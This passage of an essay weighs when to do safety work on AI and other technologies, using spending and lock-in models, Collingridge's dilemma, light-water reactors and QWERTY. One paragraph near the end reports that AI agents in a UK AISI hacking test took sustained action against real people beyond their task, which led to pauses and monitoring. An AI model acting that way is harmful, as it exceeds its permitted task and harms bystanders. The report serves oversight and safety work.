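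Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised the separate difficulty that researchers can't save their working time for later. An alignment researcher who takes another job this year doesn't cause two to appear later. A funder can save money, but if the danger becomes obvious, plenty of other money will arrive at the same time, and people able to use it will still be scarce. Hanson answered that some resource must be movable from now to later, or there would be nothing to debate. That is true, but the researcher's real alternative may be to work on another problem today, and Hanson's argument from the growth of savings doesn't apply to a choice between two present uses of her time.

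Nobody in this exchange measured the serial depth of alignment research, and doing so would be hard before the work is finished. AI may also change the answer. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor consider this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They point out that once an AI can do a particular job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as the money allows. This would relieve a shortage of talent, but it would shorten a chain of dependent steps only if the AI also completed each step faster than a person could. In either case, these workers arrive late, when there may be little time to use them.

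### How long a field takes to build

Hanson's advice to build a field only shortly before people need it is hard to follow without knowing how long that takes. Ord gives an example in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. About ten years earlier, he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

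A field that starts with ten people and grows by 40 percent a year reaches about 300 in ten years, so the arithmetic in Ord's account is at least unremarkable. His account is still a single example, and a field whose subject is constantly in the news probably grows faster than most. Ord noted in 2014 that business examples of serial work seldom involved more than a couple of years, but a new field has to train its own people, while a company can hire people trained elsewhere.

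If ten years is about right, founders would have to predict that far ahead when people will need the field. Founders who wait for a clear sign and then get three years' notice will have few experienced people when the need arrives, while those who start twenty years too soon will have paid for two decades of work on a poorly understood problem. Which mistake is worse depends on how much of the early work would still be useful, so nearsightedness matters here too.

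### When AI might come sooner than expected

Ord's advice to build first assumes that there will be time to do the direct work afterwards. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015), then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered the possibility that there won't be. He compared safety work for a scenario in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015 with safety work for one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. Almost everyone at the time thought the later scenario much more likely, and he asked whether that was enough reason to concentrate on it.

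One extra AI safety researcher is a larger share of the total if AI comes soon, because only people who start early can help. If AI comes late, a great many people will have had decades to work on its safety, in a richer world that may also be paying more attention. The extra researcher is therefore worth more if AI comes soon, provided that additional work brings diminishing returns.

Cotton-Barratt's model of diminishing returns starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose it might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely to contain the answer. The chance that x researcher-years will be enough is then

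P(x) = ln(x/10) / ln(10,000)

Success rises with the logarithm of effort. Each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points, and each doubling adds about 7.5. The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve:

P′(x) = 1 / (x × ln(10,000)) ≈ 0.11/x

The marginal value of work is inversely proportional to the total effort the problem will ever receive. If a problem will get 100 researcher-years, one more year raises the chance of success by about a tenth of a percentage point, and if it will get 1,000, one more year adds a tenth as much.

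The formula leaves out any difference in difficulty between the two scenarios, but this probably matters little. In this model, difficulty matters only through the number of orders of magnitude it might span. Even if that is six for one problem and three for the other, the comparison changes only by a factor of two. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a similar point with doublings. If doubling the resources gives an ordinary problem a 10 percent chance of being solved, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance, and few solvable problems are that hard. Both arguments assume logarithmic returns, however, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change his conclusions substantially.

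He then wrote the value of extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, as a product:

v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be (which allows for nearsightedness), and r is the total work each problem will receive by the time people need a solution. This version assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do.

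For a contrasting model, he assumed that work attracts more work, so that the total on each problem grows exponentially. If h is the work people have done so far, one more unit raises the total by a fraction 1/h, and the total stays higher by that fraction until the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that gain is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The comparison becomes:

v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon)

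Researchers at the institute supplied estimates of the four ratios.

| Ratio | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon, against later | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to the soon problem, against the later one | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work the later problem will get, against the soon one | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work on the later problem, against the soon one | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

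With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so extra work aimed at an early arrival was worth roughly three times as much as work aimed at a late one, although these researchers thought an early arrival less than a quarter as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work aimed at a late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as work aimed at an early one. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

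The answer is very sensitive to the estimates. If everything else stays at the median but the later problem will get only 1.4 times as much work, the direct-work ratio falls from 3.3 to 0.46, which favours the later problem. If it will get 30 times as much, the ratio is almost 10. The model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every quantity and 153 with the highest. The estimates were a few colleagues' guesses, most of them made without discussion, and Cotton-Barratt said that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse a definite conclusion. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, and that there was a weak case for doing more on early arrival.

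He also saw a social reason why people might neglect the possibility that AI arrives soon. Someone who acts on a 1 percent chance of early AI will probably look foolish afterwards, because once the date has passed the chance will seem to have been zero. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look wasted. Hanson had the opposite worry, and told AI Impacts that if many people raise the alarm before AI risk is acute, the public will come to see such alarms as mistaken and take them less seriously once it is. Cotton-Barratt accepted that danger but thought people could guard against it, presumably by stating low probabilities as low.

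The 0.22 figure dates from 2015, and the "soon" window now has only about nine years left. If both scenarios were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the direct-work ratio would be 15, and even the growth model would favour early arrival by three to one. But other inputs must have changed too, since far more people work on the near-term problem now than in 2015.

In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor ask a similar question about worlds in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Less time makes direct work scarcer and the risk greater, but more time lets money and understanding build up. They note that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. They also estimate that if people avoided an AI takeover, the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable with a 2035 arrival than with a 2027 one. At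 50 percent, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to lower it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 world to have more leverage there.

They think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet that test. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The note is explicitly rough, and its estimate of the future's value depends heavily on political guesses, such as how much influence China would have at each date. But its distinction between people and money is useful, because when little time is left, an expert's work may have early leverage while a large endowment has almost none.

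### How fast a funder should spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the question into one about budgets. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. If M is the money, r its rate of growth, and x the amount spent on each purpose, then the money changes each year by

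M′ = rM − x(research) − x(influence)

Spending builds a stock of research and a stock of influence, with sharply diminishing returns. Under the model's main settings, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 percent more research, and doubling spending on influence produces 15 percent more influence. This favours steady spending over a rush at the end. Both stocks also decay. Half of any influence is gone in under three years, as new companies and people take over the field.

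Research and influence together make up what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness. The chance Q that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of it, so extra preparation does little when people are almost wholly unprepared, a lot in the middle, and little again once success is nearly certain. The funder tries to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The last factor takes off about 2 percent a year, mainly for the chance that some other disaster makes the work useless. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest U.

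Their best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year, were roughly these:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was actually spending at most 3 percent. Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. They assumed that at least a sixth of Open Philanthropy's $17.8 billion was meant for AI risk, which gives a rate of about 2.6 percent.

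The bottom row of the table shows the effect of the S-curve. When the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat part at the left, where a little more preparation barely helps. If AGI is decades away, the funder does better to save and spend heavily later to reach the steep part. If AGI is likely by 2030, the funder has no time to do this and spends over a third of the money every year.

Compared with spending 4 percent a year indefinitely, the best plan raised U by 39 percent when the problem was of medium difficulty and the median AGI date was 2030, but by less than 2 percent when the problem was hard and the median was 2050. In the model, then, underspending is a serious mistake mainly when AGI is near. A funder who is unsure of the date may lose a lot by spending too slowly if AGI is near, but loses little by spending too fast if it is distant, at least over this range of rates.

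Cook and Corlouer also tested serial depth by letting research become either cheaper or more expensive as the stock of it grew. Research might become cheaper because the field had broken its problems into pieces that many people could work on, or more expensive because everyone was waiting for a few people to solve a few central problems. Both changes raised the best rate of early spending. They found the increase in the second, serial case surprising and left it for later work, so it gives only weak support to the argument for starting early.

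The main results assume no warning. When Cook and Corlouer added a late alarm that let the funder spend a tenth of the money over the last six months, U rose by 36 percent. An alarm a year ahead, with a fifth of the money spent after it, raised U by 56 percent. The best rate of spending before the alarm also rose, probably because of how the model treats the final months. Money buys very little new research then, because only a few people in the leading laboratories can do anything useful, but their work goes further if earlier research exists. Hanson and Bostrom instead expect safety work to become most productive once the real system is available. The model can't settle their dispute with advocates of early work, because its result depends on an assumption about how productive late work is, which is what they disagree about.

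The model's makers list other limits. They thought the worst was that it handles research by outsiders poorly, even though academics or AI companies may solve part of the problem anyway, especially if AGI is far off. In the model, spending can't delay AGI and AI can't speed up safety research. The user has to choose about 40 numbers, and Cook, who made the published guesses, said he thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. The search doesn't always find the best plan.

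In November 2022 Cook replaced the single guesses with ranges and ran the model many times. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. He cautioned that he had used few samples. These rates are above the community's actual spending rate but well below the most striking figure, 35 percent.

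Cook and Corlouer's financial inputs were soon out of date. In October 2022, they put the movement's wealth at about $32 billion, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed the following month, and he lost his fortune. Hanson's case for saving assumes that savings grow, but a movement can also lose its savings, as this one lost more than half of its estimated wealth.

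### Planning for a wide range of dates

All these calculations need a date for AI, or at least a probability for each date. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues against choosing between short and long timelines. He forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

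Ord gives two reasons for such a wide spread. Well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that most of the others are mistaken. Many experts are also very unsure themselves. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading voice for short timelines, had a median estimate of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. His most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who planned only for 2030 would be wrong in most of the cases Kokotajlo thinks possible.

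Ord argues against waiting for better information, even when uncertainty is wide. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only hasty and crude responses will be left, so waiting would have little option value. He compares an official who picks whichever date is convenient to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

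He advises preparing for several dates at once. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for AI arriving early, when the world will be least ready. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too much on early arrival and neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He also favours plans that don't depend on who holds power today, because different companies and governments may be in charge if AI arrives in 2035 or later.

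Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so even if the book would then be worthless, its expected value falls by only 20 percent. An option that was several times better than the next one would still be the best after that loss. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI. He adds that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it than will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

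The result depends on the forecast, but not very sharply. If transformative AI had even odds of arriving within five years, the book would keep half its value instead of 80 percent, and a project three times as good as the alternative would still be the better choice. Many forecasters moved to earlier dates during 2026, but in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

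The book calculation also assumes that the work is useless once transformative AI arrives, which may be too pessimistic. *Timelines to what* reports that Ryan Greenblatt gives a 50 percent chance that AI research will be automated by March 2031. But he places only 15 percent of what he calls "decision importance" before 2029, and 40 percent after 2036. If important decisions continue for years after AI starts doing the research, people still in training today may be ready for many of them. Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at early arrival deserves extra weight because so few people are doing it. Cotton-Barratt made the same argument in 2015 using longer timelines.

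People who agree on a forecast may still do best to prepare for different timelines within it. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that staff at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, because they can act immediately. High-school students should focus on longer ones, since they will have little influence if AI arrives before they finish their education.

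## Early choices that later become hard to reverse

Work has early leverage if it achieves most when done early, while an early choice point is a decision that will soon become hard to reverse. Either can exist without the other. Recruiting for a research field may have early leverage even though no decision is about to become hard to reverse, since founders who start five years late still get some recruits. A decision can also become hard to reverse without ever having given anyone leverage, if nobody could have influenced it or nobody knew which outcome to aim for.

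Sometimes an identifiable person, such as an official who orders one type of reactor, makes the decision. It can also result from thousands of purchases by people who weren't thinking about it.

An early choice point justifies early work on a risk only if it passes four tests:

1. The choice closes before the harm is visible. Otherwise people can wait for the harm and then choose.
2. The effect of the choice persists. If people can repair the damage later at a reasonable price, they have lost little by choosing badly.
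3. Someone can influence the choice now.
4. People can know now which option is safer.

Steven Byrnes's claim that today's research will determine what kind of AGI arrives would have to pass all four tests. The fourth is the hardest, and according to a well-known argument, claims tend to fail it just when they pass the other three.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people could control a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

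His example, retold in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today those effects are obvious but hard to change. *Locked into the car* (2018), from Australia's learned academies (ACOLA), attributes this difficulty to mass adoption and the roads, car parks and repair facilities that grew up around the car.

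By 1908, it may already have been too late to change which engine cars used. Petrol, steam and electric motors competed to power the first cars. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, dates petrol's decisive advantage in North America to between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. But scientists didn't work out how exhaust fumes turn into smog until the 1950s, so even an official with complete power over car engines in 1897 would have lacked one of the main arguments against petrol.

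The first three tests are easiest to pass when a technology is new, because few machines exist, few people earn their living from them, and a modest effort can still change the design. But with so few machines, there is also little evidence about what they do. If Collingridge is right, the people with the most power over a technology usually know the least about how to use that power.

Croy objects that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, because they already knew a great deal about roads, traffic and power stations. He thinks that for many technologies, perhaps most, people can predict some consequences fairly reliably and others hardly at all. So the dilemma is a reason to expect trouble with the fourth test, but someone still has to examine each case.

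### Choosing what people can undo

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and is cheap to fix.

He also wrote that long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure make a technology hard to correct. He found these features in high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Even without knowing what will go wrong with a power station, a planner can see that abandoning one of twenty small stations would be easier than abandoning the only large one.

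This makes the fourth test easier to pass. Someone who can't tell which option is safer may still be able to tell which is easier to reverse, because reversibility depends largely on the design and on experience with similar projects.

Collingridge also explained how planners can miss their own mistakes. Suppose they forecast growing demand for electricity and build large power stations in case it comes. Consumers respond to the extra supply by using more, so the forecast comes true, and the planners conclude that they were right to build. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. It makes the first test harder to apply, because a choice can become hard to reverse while the evidence seems to support it.

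Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money, but Croy's main criticism is that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much to spend on it. To choose a sensible budget for detecting and correcting errors, a developer needs some idea of how frequent and how serious the errors will be. Collingridge said that this sort of prediction was impossible. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody expected the pollution.

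Croy is right that some prediction is necessary, but a rough one may be enough. Suppose a flexible design costs 5 more than a rigid one, and correcting a mistake costs 10 with the flexible design and 40 with the rigid one. The flexible design is worth the extra money if the chance of a mistake is above one in six, so people only have to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that. Croy's own proposal, which is more modest than Collingridge's, is that while people know very little, they should develop several different options and make sure that some are easy to correct.

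A more serious limit is that people have to survive a mistake to correct it, so quick detection and cheap repair don't help if the first failure might be catastrophic. For such cases, Collingridge advised avoiding decisions that people can't take in small steps. This agrees with the economists' findings on irreversible all-or-nothing choices, but it is an argument against the technology, or at least for delaying it, and gives no guidance to someone who can't stop it.

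### Who notices the mistake

Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma and neglect the rest of Collingridge's work. In their reading, Collingridge cared less about timing than about who can object. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that error is unavoidable, so a good decision is one that critics can expose as mistaken and reverse. He took from the political scientist Charles Lindblom the idea of proceeding by small changes, with the affected groups bargaining at each step.

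He therefore distrusted any arrangement that shielded experts from criticism. One of his examples was Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. On this view, early work on a technology's risks should include funding independent critics and giving them access to the facts, which is possible before anyone knows what they will find.

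Genus and Stirling also list problems Collingridge left unsolved. He didn't explain how to identify the people a technology will affect before it exists, or how they could get their way against powerful companies. Small steps also don't fit well with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for large, rapid changes. He wanted to give each interest group a veto, but if the veto covers changes as well as new projects, a group that profits from a technology can use it to block a correction.

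### How people have escaped the dilemma

Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks things have gone better than Collingridge expected. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson accepts that the conflict between knowledge and control is real and widespread, but argues that rich democracies have still managed many technological risks well, and he looks for the conditions that made this possible.

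Often a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A factory may use a novel process, but regulators can still measure what goes in and what comes out, and chemists know how those substances behave. As Parson puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". In these cases people can pass the fourth test early but may still act late for political reasons. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up, though they then largely succeeded. The petrol engine persisted for over a century, but much of the harm from each engine was shorter-lived, so the second test has to apply to the harm as well as the machine.

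In nuclear power and aviation, people knew much less about how a disaster might happen but had unusually strong control. A few competent organisations ran the equipment, almost everyone agreed that disasters had to be prevented, and engineers could layer safety systems without knowing exactly which failure they were guarding against.

Parson found similarly strong control over a few scientific experiments that some experts feared could be catastrophic, including early gene splicing and certain particle collisions. Public agencies funded most of the work, and the researchers knew one another. He is careful about calling these cases successes, because scientists knew so little about the risk that the absence of disaster in the gene-splicing and collider cases may have been luck.

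Control has been slower and more bitterly contested when scientists discovered a new way for an established product to do harm, as with smog and the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer. The discovery was uncertain at first, and companies that sold the product had a reason to exaggerate the uncertainty. Parson also expects trouble when the harm depends on how people react to a technology, as with smartphone use while driving. He expects it too when one name covers a loose collection of techniques, as with artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. A rule defined by such a name may cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, and developers can evade it with small changes.

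For the hard cases, he proposes a more speculative risk assessment, in which experts ask how people might want to use a new ability and try to set bounds on the possibilities. He also wants governments to impose some controls before they know exactly which ones they need, then tighten or loosen them as evidence arrives. His example is gene-editing kits, which sold for about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of hobbyists have them, he sees only two broad options: to have intervened earlier in the research, or to hope for the best.

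Early controls of this kind fit Collingridge's advice only if governments loosen them when they prove unnecessary. Parson would give technical experts more power to adjust the controls, and he admits that this raises problems of accountability. Collingridge would probably have objected, because he thought experts working for large organisations were usually too optimistic.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

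Unlike Collingridge and Parson, the economist Brian Arthur gives a way to calculate when a choice will become hard to reverse. He built a simple model of path dependence, in which the final result depends on the order of early events as well as on people's preferences and the merits of the options.

In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and each permanently chooses one of two designs, A or B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each design becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because users may learn how to improve it or may benefit from using what others use. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges, since a gauge is worth more to a railway if the connecting lines use it too.

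Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 8 to someone who prefers A, with the values reversed for someone who prefers B. Each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.5 to its value. If n(A) and n(B) are the numbers who have already chosen each, someone who prefers B compares:

Value of A = 8 + 0.5 × n(A)

Value of B = 10 + 0.5 × n(B)

She switches to A when n(A) exceeds n(B) by more than 4. Once A leads by 5, everyone who arrives picks A, whatever they would have preferred at the start. Each of them increases A's lead, so B never catches up.

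While the lead is small, each choice is equally likely to go to either design, like the toss of a fair coin. On average, it takes 25 choices for one design to get 5 ahead. An observer can be sure that one of them will win but can't know which. The winner isn't necessarily better, because the designs in this example are equally good on average.

The table shows what it would cost to persuade the next person to pick the design that is behind.

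| Lead of the leading design | Cost if she prefers the trailing design | Cost if she prefers the leading design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 100 | 48 | 52 |

A government that wants A to win can raise its chances at little cost by acting at the start. If the first person to arrive prefers B, a payment of 2 makes her choose A, and A's chance of winning rises from 40 to 60 percent. If the government waits until B leads by 100, it has to pay 96 people in a row a total of about 2,500 to cut the lead to 4. A then has only a one in ten chance of winning without further help.

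Arthur concluded that small subsidies have no effect once a design has locked in, while very large ones may drive out the leading design and create a new monopoly. He advised a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the start. But he also noted that it can be hard to know what a technology would eventually be worth.

A variation shows why. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and initially values A at 10 and B at 8, but each adopter of A adds 0.1 to its value, while each adopter of B would add 0.5. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after her. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20. If those people had chosen B, it would be worth 58. Early intervention would do a lot of good here, but only if someone knew at the start how fast each design would improve, and nobody would have used B enough by then to find out.

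The model also leaves out several ways to avoid lock-in. Arthur assumed that people can't wait, that they ignore what later adopters will do, and that no company owns a design and promotes it. If the gains from wider use eventually run out, both designs may survive. If a design becomes more expensive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does once the best dam sites have gone, the market tends to correct an early lead. But looking ahead doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that expectations about what others will choose can make it more likely.

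### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) used the new theory to explain why light water dominates even though many people thought other designs were better. He traced the result largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily to drive submarines. By the time a market for civilian reactors appeared, light water had a long head start. Gas-cooled reactors had seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, so light water's success wasn't inevitable.

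The choice quickly became hard to reverse. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), two manufacturers sold 14 early plants at fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them. Electricity companies took the low prices as a sign that nuclear plants were cheap, and many ordered more without a fixed price. Figures for the actual cost of building and running the earliest commercial plants became available only after the companies had ordered most of the plants that exist today.

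This case passes the first test, at least for cost, and largely passes the second, since light water still dominates. It also passes the third, because governments led the early development of reactors and a few officials could have changed its direction. It is much less clear that those officials could have known which reactor was safer. Every design was new in the 1950s, and even now we can't fairly compare light water with a mature gas-cooled reactor, because gas-cooled designs never received the same investment. Other designs also had dangers. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl used graphite to slow its neutrons, and its operators would almost certainly have been no worse off with a standard Western design.

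Officials in the 1950s therefore had weak grounds for choosing a different reactor design, but better grounds for slowing orders until the first full-scale plants had run for a few years and for paying to continue developing one or two rival designs. This would have meant some delay and some money spent on reactors that nobody eventually wanted, but the electricity companies would have chosen using real cost figures.

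The case also shows that people can do a lot to improve safety after a design is entrenched. Parson cites estimates that about 35 people died soon after the Chernobyl accident and that radiation will eventually kill about 4,000 more. He puts deaths from US coal-fired power stations at 13,200 in 2010 alone. Estimates of Chernobyl deaths vary widely, and a few decades is a short time for judging the risk of a rare disaster. But if Parson is roughly right, the risk to the public has not been high, even though the reactor that became locked in was one many thought second-best.

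### The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in and probably the most disputed. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose typewriter jammed when certain keys were struck in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce jamming, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 machines with this keyboard. By the mid-1890s, the industry was rapidly settling on it, even though newer machines no longer needed it to prevent jams.

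David gives three reasons why QWERTY became locked in. First, typists' training had to match the layout of their machines. Second, each new QWERTY user made the layout more attractive to the next employer or student. Third, typists couldn't easily retrain. Manufacturers, by contrast, could switch layouts cheaply, so makers of rival keyboards began offering QWERTY too. The lock-in came mostly from typists' training, so anyone who had looked only at the machines would have thought the choice was still open.

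David called QWERTY the "wrong system". He relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists switched to a layout patented by August Dvorak in 1932. Their gain in speed covered the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Dvorak was apparently involved in the Navy study, and even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page about his layout, concedes that the study's experiments were biased at best. In the 1950s Earle Strong repeated the comparison for the US government with proper controls, and his results ended serious official interest in switching. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that the argument continues because Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and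 Margolis of leaving out inconvenient facts about Strong. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, called QWERTY's inefficiency a misconception that David's article had helped to entrench.

Liebowitz and Margolis also had a broader objection, which matters more for early intervention than the question of typing speed. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but nobody loses by it, as when a country drives on the left. In the second, people come to regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. *QWERTY in the Long Run* (Langlois, 2009) describes the third as a result that is regrettable afterwards and was somehow "remediable" beforehand. Liebowitz and Margolis thought convincing examples of this third degree were very hard to find.

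Their third degree comes close to requiring all four tests, and QWERTY fails it even if Dvorak's layout is faster. Changing the standard would have been cheap in 1880, when 5,000 machines were in use. But touch typing only arrived in the late 1880s, so nobody knew in 1880 that the best keyboard would be one suited to typing from memory with ten fingers. A government that had imposed a standard then would probably have chosen one for people hunting for letters with four fingers. By the 1890s people had better information, and at least one rival layout put ten of the most useful letters in the home row, where typists rest their fingers, but QWERTY was already becoming hard to replace.

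Laboratory evidence also supports the sceptics. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up experimental markets to see whether people would stay with an inferior product. They found no case of it and concluded that the danger was mostly "in the minds of theorists" (quoted in Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). This should lower our estimate of how often lock-in does harm, but perhaps not by much, because the participants had not spent years learning a skill or decades building roads.

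The sceptics' evidence also comes from products whose faults harm the buyer. An employer whose typists are slow loses money, so she has a reason to look for a better keyboard and manufacturers have a reason to sell her one. The buyer of a machine that endangers other people has much less reason to look for a safer design. So even if markets are quite good at replacing bad keyboards, they may be poor at replacing dangerous technologies.

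## Whether a warning will come in time

People can safely leave a danger until it shows itself only if it does so early enough for them to respond. A warning sign is an observation showing that a risk is near enough, and clear enough, to justify large-scale work. Waiting for one is safe if

time from warning to harm > time to notice + time to agree + time to do the work

Suppose some necessary safety work takes eight years because each step depends on the one before, and governments and companies need two years to decide to do it. Then the warning sign has to appear at least ten years before the work must be finished, even if everyone notices it immediately. A larger budget won't shorten the eight years of work, and it may not shorten the two years of deciding.

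Preparation can shorten the time needed to respond to a warning sign. The table is based on the same example and on the assumption that people who have already chosen a response need only three months to confirm that the sign has appeared.

| Done before the warning | Time to agree | Time to do the work | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Agreement on the sign and the response | 3 months | 8 years | 8 years 3 months |
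| The first five years of the serial work | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Both | 3 months | 3 years | 3 years 3 months |

Early work therefore makes a late warning more useful, which may be why, in Cook and Corlouer's model, the prospect of an alarm raised the best rate of spending before it. If Hanson is right that few steps in safety work have to be done one after another, the work might take only a year or two, and reaching agreement could take the longest.

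People agree most quickly when those who see the warning sign also control the danger. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. AISI could make these changes without passing a law or persuading a competitor, and by the start of October it could resume most of its testing.

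### Hanson's tracking system

Hanson told AI Impacts he was mostly sceptical that any big problems required people to coordinate before concrete signs of them appeared. He proposed a tracking system in which experts would list the difficult aspects of each problem in AI and mark the ones that current systems could handle.

Hanson also wanted to follow data on jobs. The US database O*NET divides work into about 800 categories, and over twenty years people had rated each one from 1 to 5 for how automated it was. He found that 25 mundane variables predicted half the variation in these ratings, and that the pattern had hardly changed. A break in this pattern might show that AI had begun to matter in a new way.

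He conceded that such data measure AI's actual effects, not its extreme possibilities. Any warning from them is also likely to come late, since companies may take years to adopt a system that can already do a job, and a dangerous ability could appear in a system inside an AI laboratory before any employer had bought that system. His list of unsolved problems would probably provide an earlier warning, but he didn't say how many of them would have to be solved before people should act, or how much time people would then have.

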